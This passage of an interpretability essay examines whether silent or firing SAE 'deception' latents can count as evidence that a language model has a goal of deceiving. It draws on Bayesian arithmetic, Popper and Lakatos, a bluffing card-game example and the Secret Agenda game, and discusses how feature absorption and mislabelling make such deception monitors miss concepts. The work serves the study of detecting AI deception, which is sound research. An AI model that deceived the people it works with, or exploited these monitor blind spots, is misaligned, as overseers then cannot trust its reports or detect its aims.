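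Probability theory offers a way to divide the blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula that Michael Strevens derived in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). Let $h$ be the goal hypothesis, $a$ the claim that all five premises are true, and $d$ the latent's silence. Then

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\;P(h)$$

The formula assumes that the silence matters only because it rules out $h$ and $a$ being true together. If the premises are also independent of the goal hypothesis, some invented starting points give these results:

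| Goal hypothesis, before | Premises, before | Goal hypothesis, after | Premises, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 82% |
| 50% | 59% | 29% | 42% |
| 90% | 59% | 79% | 13% |

The 59% figure is based on a 90% chance for each premise. In the last row, a researcher who was already confident about the goal ends up nearly certain that something is wrong with the SAE or its label. Gershman stresses that this need not be motivated reasoning, because it follows from the starting probabilities. But the researcher then needs support for the 90% from something other than the latent, such as the model's behavior in other situations, or they are only defending a guess.

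### Ad hoc excuses and two planets

Karl Popper thought that a new assumption could always rescue a refuted theory, but in a passage quoted in *Circuits and Synapses*, he warns that such a rescue destroys or at least lowers the theory's scientific status. He objected to *ad hoc* changes, which are made only to escape the refutation. Physicists who believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, made such a change after an experiment failed to detect it. They proposed electrical effects of exactly the size needed to hide the ether, and Popper objected that this only restored agreement with the experiment.

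Imre Lakatos was more forgiving than Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he held that scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it. This is good science if each change leads to new and surprising predictions, and some of those predictions turn out to be true. Lakatos called such a research programme progressive. In a degenerating programme, the changes lead to no new predictions, or the predictions keep turning out false.

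The orbits of Uranus and Mercury show the difference. Uranus's orbit did not match Newton's theory, and astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently worked out how an eighth planet could explain the discrepancy, and a year later astronomers found Neptune by telescope. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, so Le Verrier used the same method to propose a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

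The two proposals were about equally respectable before anyone checked them. Both kept Newton's theory by adding an unseen planet, and both said roughly where to find it. One succeeded and the other failed because observers found one planet but not the other.

An absorption defence should likewise identify the latent that absorbed the concept and predict something the researcher has not yet observed. In the card-game example, where the "deception" latent missed 38 of 40 bluffs, the candidate is the "poker" latent. If it has absorbed the deception direction, at least two further results should follow:

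- In new text about card players, such as chapters from novels, the "deception" latent should stay silent on the bluffs where the "poker" latent fires, and the "poker" latent should supply the missing direction.
- On bluffs that the "poker" latent does not cover, such as those in a dice game, the "deception" latent should fire.

The dice prediction is the riskier of the two. If the model doesn't represent bluffing as deception at all, the "deception" latent shouldn't fire on dice either.

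Suppose the feature doesn't fire on dice. A defender can propose that a "dice" latent has absorbed the concept, then propose an "auction" latent after the next failure. Either proposal could be true, and the defender can test both. But if the defender never finds these latents, or proposes each one only after the failure it explains, the defence is ad hoc. The claim that "some latent must have absorbed it" should be rejected outright, because it fits every possible failure and doesn't specify which latent to look for.

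False positives are also a risk. If 60 latents fire on a bluff in Gemma 2 2B, about seven of them will pass the 0.025 cosine threshold by chance, so a researcher who looks through the active latents after the fact will almost always find a candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a larger space of possible explanations makes a spurious fit more likely. Choosing the candidate on one set of bluffs and testing it on another is an easy safeguard.

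The comparison with Neptune fails in one respect. Le Verrier and Adams used Newton's law to calculate how the new planet would act on Uranus, so the discovery also supported Newton. The prediction about dice does not use the goal hypothesis. It follows from claims about how the model represents bluffs and how the SAE divides them, and would be just as good for a model that understood bluffing but had no goal of deceiving anyone. A successful absorption defence therefore removes an objection to the goal hypothesis without adding much support. (Even Neptune did not make Newton's theory true.)

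The defence does not have to succeed at once. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift over the year, but for nearly three centuries after Copernicus nobody saw this, because the shift was too small for any instrument before 1838. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep the theory in the meantime. A researcher may reasonably keep a goal hypothesis that has other evidence behind it, provided they present absorption as a suspicion, not a finding.

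### Whether any silence could count against a goal

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and they warn that latents may be inherently unreliable classifiers, giving deceptive behavior as one example. If every SAE absorbs, one could object that a defender of a goal hypothesis can blame absorption whenever a latent fails to fire, so no such failure could ever count against the hypothesis.

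But absorption in every SAE is not absorption on every input. Even in the sparsest SAE in Dvořák's spelling tests, it affected only about 13% of tokens. How much a silence counts depends on how often the latent misses the concept. Suppose the researcher starts out 50% confident that the concept is present, and the latent is silent on 99% of inputs that lack it:

| Chance of silence when the concept is present | Confidence that it is present, after one silence |
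|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 95% | 49% |

The feature's failure to fire is worthless as evidence only in the last row. That row applies to the card-game bluffs because the researcher has counted the feature's misses there. Pointing out that absorption occurs in all SAEs is not enough to justify using that row.

They also cannot assume the 13% row, because that rate is for spelling, and the miss rate has to be measured on the concept itself. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions and use the results to guide practice, so Duhem's argument does not defeat Popper's approach. One way to test an assumption is to pair it with a different hypothesis that nobody doubts. Instructed lies serve this purpose, despite their limits, because counting the latent's misses on them measures the miss rate that the defence relies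 on.

However common absorption is, an absorbing latent still has to write the parent's direction. If well-controlled probes detect no such direction on these inputs, at any layer where the model would need it, absorption cannot explain the feature's failure to fire. The defender could still say that the model represents deception nonlinearly, but that is a different explanation and needs its own test.

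Repeated failures weaken the defence further. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* reports a psychology experiment in which one of five predictions failed. It attributes the failure to auxiliary assumptions because the theories had done well before, but acknowledges that the theories would be at fault if they also failed with other assumptions. For a latent that fails to fire, the equivalent test is to try other layers, other SAEs, and latents chosen in other ways.

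How much each extra failure adds depends on whether the tests could all go wrong for the same reason. *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, which concerns models of interacting agents, argues that failures count for more when the auxiliary assumptions behind them are less dependent on one another. Say that five SAEs each have a 50% chance of missing a deception concept that is present. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. Now add a 20% chance that something common to all five, such as training on the same web text, silences every one of them. The chance of five misses rises to

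$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.23$$

Assume a 50% prior that the concept is present, and that the feature never fires in any of the five SAEs when the concept is absent. If it fires in none of them, confidence that the concept is present falls to 3% if the SAEs' misses are independent, but only to 18% if they are correlated. Five copies of the same SAE trained with different random seeds are therefore a poor substitute for SAEs with different designs, widths and training data.

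DeLeeuw and colleagues found four "deception" latents silent in the Secret Agenda game, but this is weaker evidence against the goal than four independent failures would be. All four latents have automatic labels, and the team checked them on much the same speeches. A single latent that had absorbed a general deception direction could have silenced several of them at once. But nobody has identified such a latent or predicted where else the four should be silent. For now, absorption in this case is a conjecture worth testing, and the silence is weak evidence against the goal.

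### One goal or several dispositions

Splitting raises a harder problem. Suppose an SAE has no general deception latent, only separate latents for fraud, broken promises and bluffing. A defender may say that the model has one goal of deceiving people, which the SAE split into three latents, while a critic may say that the model has only three narrow dispositions that appear in different situations.

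The three latents don't show whether the model represents the kinds of deception as sums $g + s_i$ of a shared direction and a specific one, or as three unrelated directions. A large enough dictionary learns one latent for each kind in either case. The absence of a general latent doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since by Dorrell's condition an optimal dictionary would not keep one that fired on everything its specific latents fired on.

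If decoder directions have the form $g + s_i$, where the shared part $g$ and the specific parts $s_i$ are orthogonal and equal in length, any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whereas unrelated directions have a similarity near zero. But a shared direction may only mean that the model recognizes fraud, broken promises and bluffing as deceptive, which a model with three separate dispositions could also do.

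Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why this ambiguity persists. Many sparse codes can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction does not single out one set of concepts. Successful steering is also ambiguous. If adding a direction makes a model refuse requests, the direction can control refusal, but it may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues want evidence that the direction's effects are specific, transfer to new kinds of input, and ideally combine properly with the model's other computations before treating it as a stable variable in the model's own computation.

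For deception, a researcher could estimate the shared direction from fraud and broken promises, then intervene on it in tasks of a different kind, such as negotiating a price or reporting on failed work. The two accounts predict different results:

| Intervention | If the model has one goal | If it has several dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared direction in a new task | It lies less but does the task as well as before | Little changes |
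| Remove only what is specific to bluffing | It finds another way to deceive | It stops bluffing, and no other deception replaces it |
| Add the shared direction where it is normally honest | It tells lies that suit the new task | It tells no coherent lies, or slips into one familiar kind |

The second row is perhaps the most informative, because much of what people mean by having a goal is pursuing the same end in different ways. None of the rows is decisive alone, since other pathways may compensate for a removed direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions for this problem.

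The tasks also need to separate deceiving from whatever it achieves. Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can tell sentiment from topic if the two always change together. In Secret Agenda, lying and winning go together, so researchers can't use the game to tell a goal of deceiving from a goal of winning.

Until someone runs such experiments, the evidence fits both accounts. *Verdict*, on the website Mechanistic Validity, has a formal category for this, "underdetermined", and treats it as a description of the current evidence, not as a failure. A researcher who uses the category has to state the rival accounts, explain why the evidence doesn't separate them, and name an experiment that would. One of its examples is a circuit in a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The circuit may track which variable is which, or it may copy from a fixed position. Changing the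 order of the variables would distinguish the two.

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a single answer to whether a model has one goal or several. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, "one goal" might describe a model at a high level and "three dispositions" at a lower one. Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. Three vehicles can share the same content, so finding three latents is compatible with the model having one goal.

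This is a fair warning against treating the SAE's latents as the model's true parts, but the dispute would be only about wording if the two accounts agreed on every possible test. Williams and colleagues themselves judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention, and the two accounts predict different behavior in new tasks.

### When the latent does fire

The same standards apply when a "deception" latent fires. Inferring a goal from the firing also requires assuming that the label is right, that the latent rarely fires on anything else, and that it tracks the model's own aim rather than the subject of the text. A researcher who accepts firing as evidence of the goal, but blames the SAE whenever the latent doesn't fire, lets no result count against the goal hypothesis.

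Probability theory forbids this. The confidence a researcher has before looking must equal the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(h) = P(h \mid \text{fires})\,P(\text{fires}) + P(h \mid \text{silent})\,P(\text{silent})$$

If a latent has some chance of firing, and its silence would leave $P(h)$ unchanged, then its firing must leave $P(h)$ unchanged too. But firing and silence don't have to be equally strong evidence. Suppose a latent fires on 10% of inputs where the goal is active and on 1% of the others. If $P(h)$ starts at 50%, firing raises it to 91%, while silence lowers it only to 48%. Absorption tends to produce latents like this, since it lowers recall without changing precision. Someone who has shown that a latent suffers from absorption may therefore give its firing much more weight than its silence.

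A wrong label does not justify the same defence. If the automatic labels are too unreliable for the silence of latent 14971 ("deception and betrayal") to count against a goal in Secret Agenda, then the firing of latent 5665 ("secrecy in interactions") cannot count in favor of one either. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score for such a label shows that the description predicts where the latent fires, not what the latent does in the model. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

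In *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, the philosopher Boge asks when support for a whole hypothesis also supports its parts. His condition is that evidence for the whole supports a particular part only if it supports the whole better than any rival hypothesis without that part. He is concerned with theories in physics and other sciences, but the condition fits here too. Suppose latent 5665 fires during a lie. This supports the combined claim that the model is reading about hidden roles and has the goal of deceiving the other players. But the claim that the model is only reading about hidden roles predicts the firing just as well, so the firing does not support the claim about the goal.
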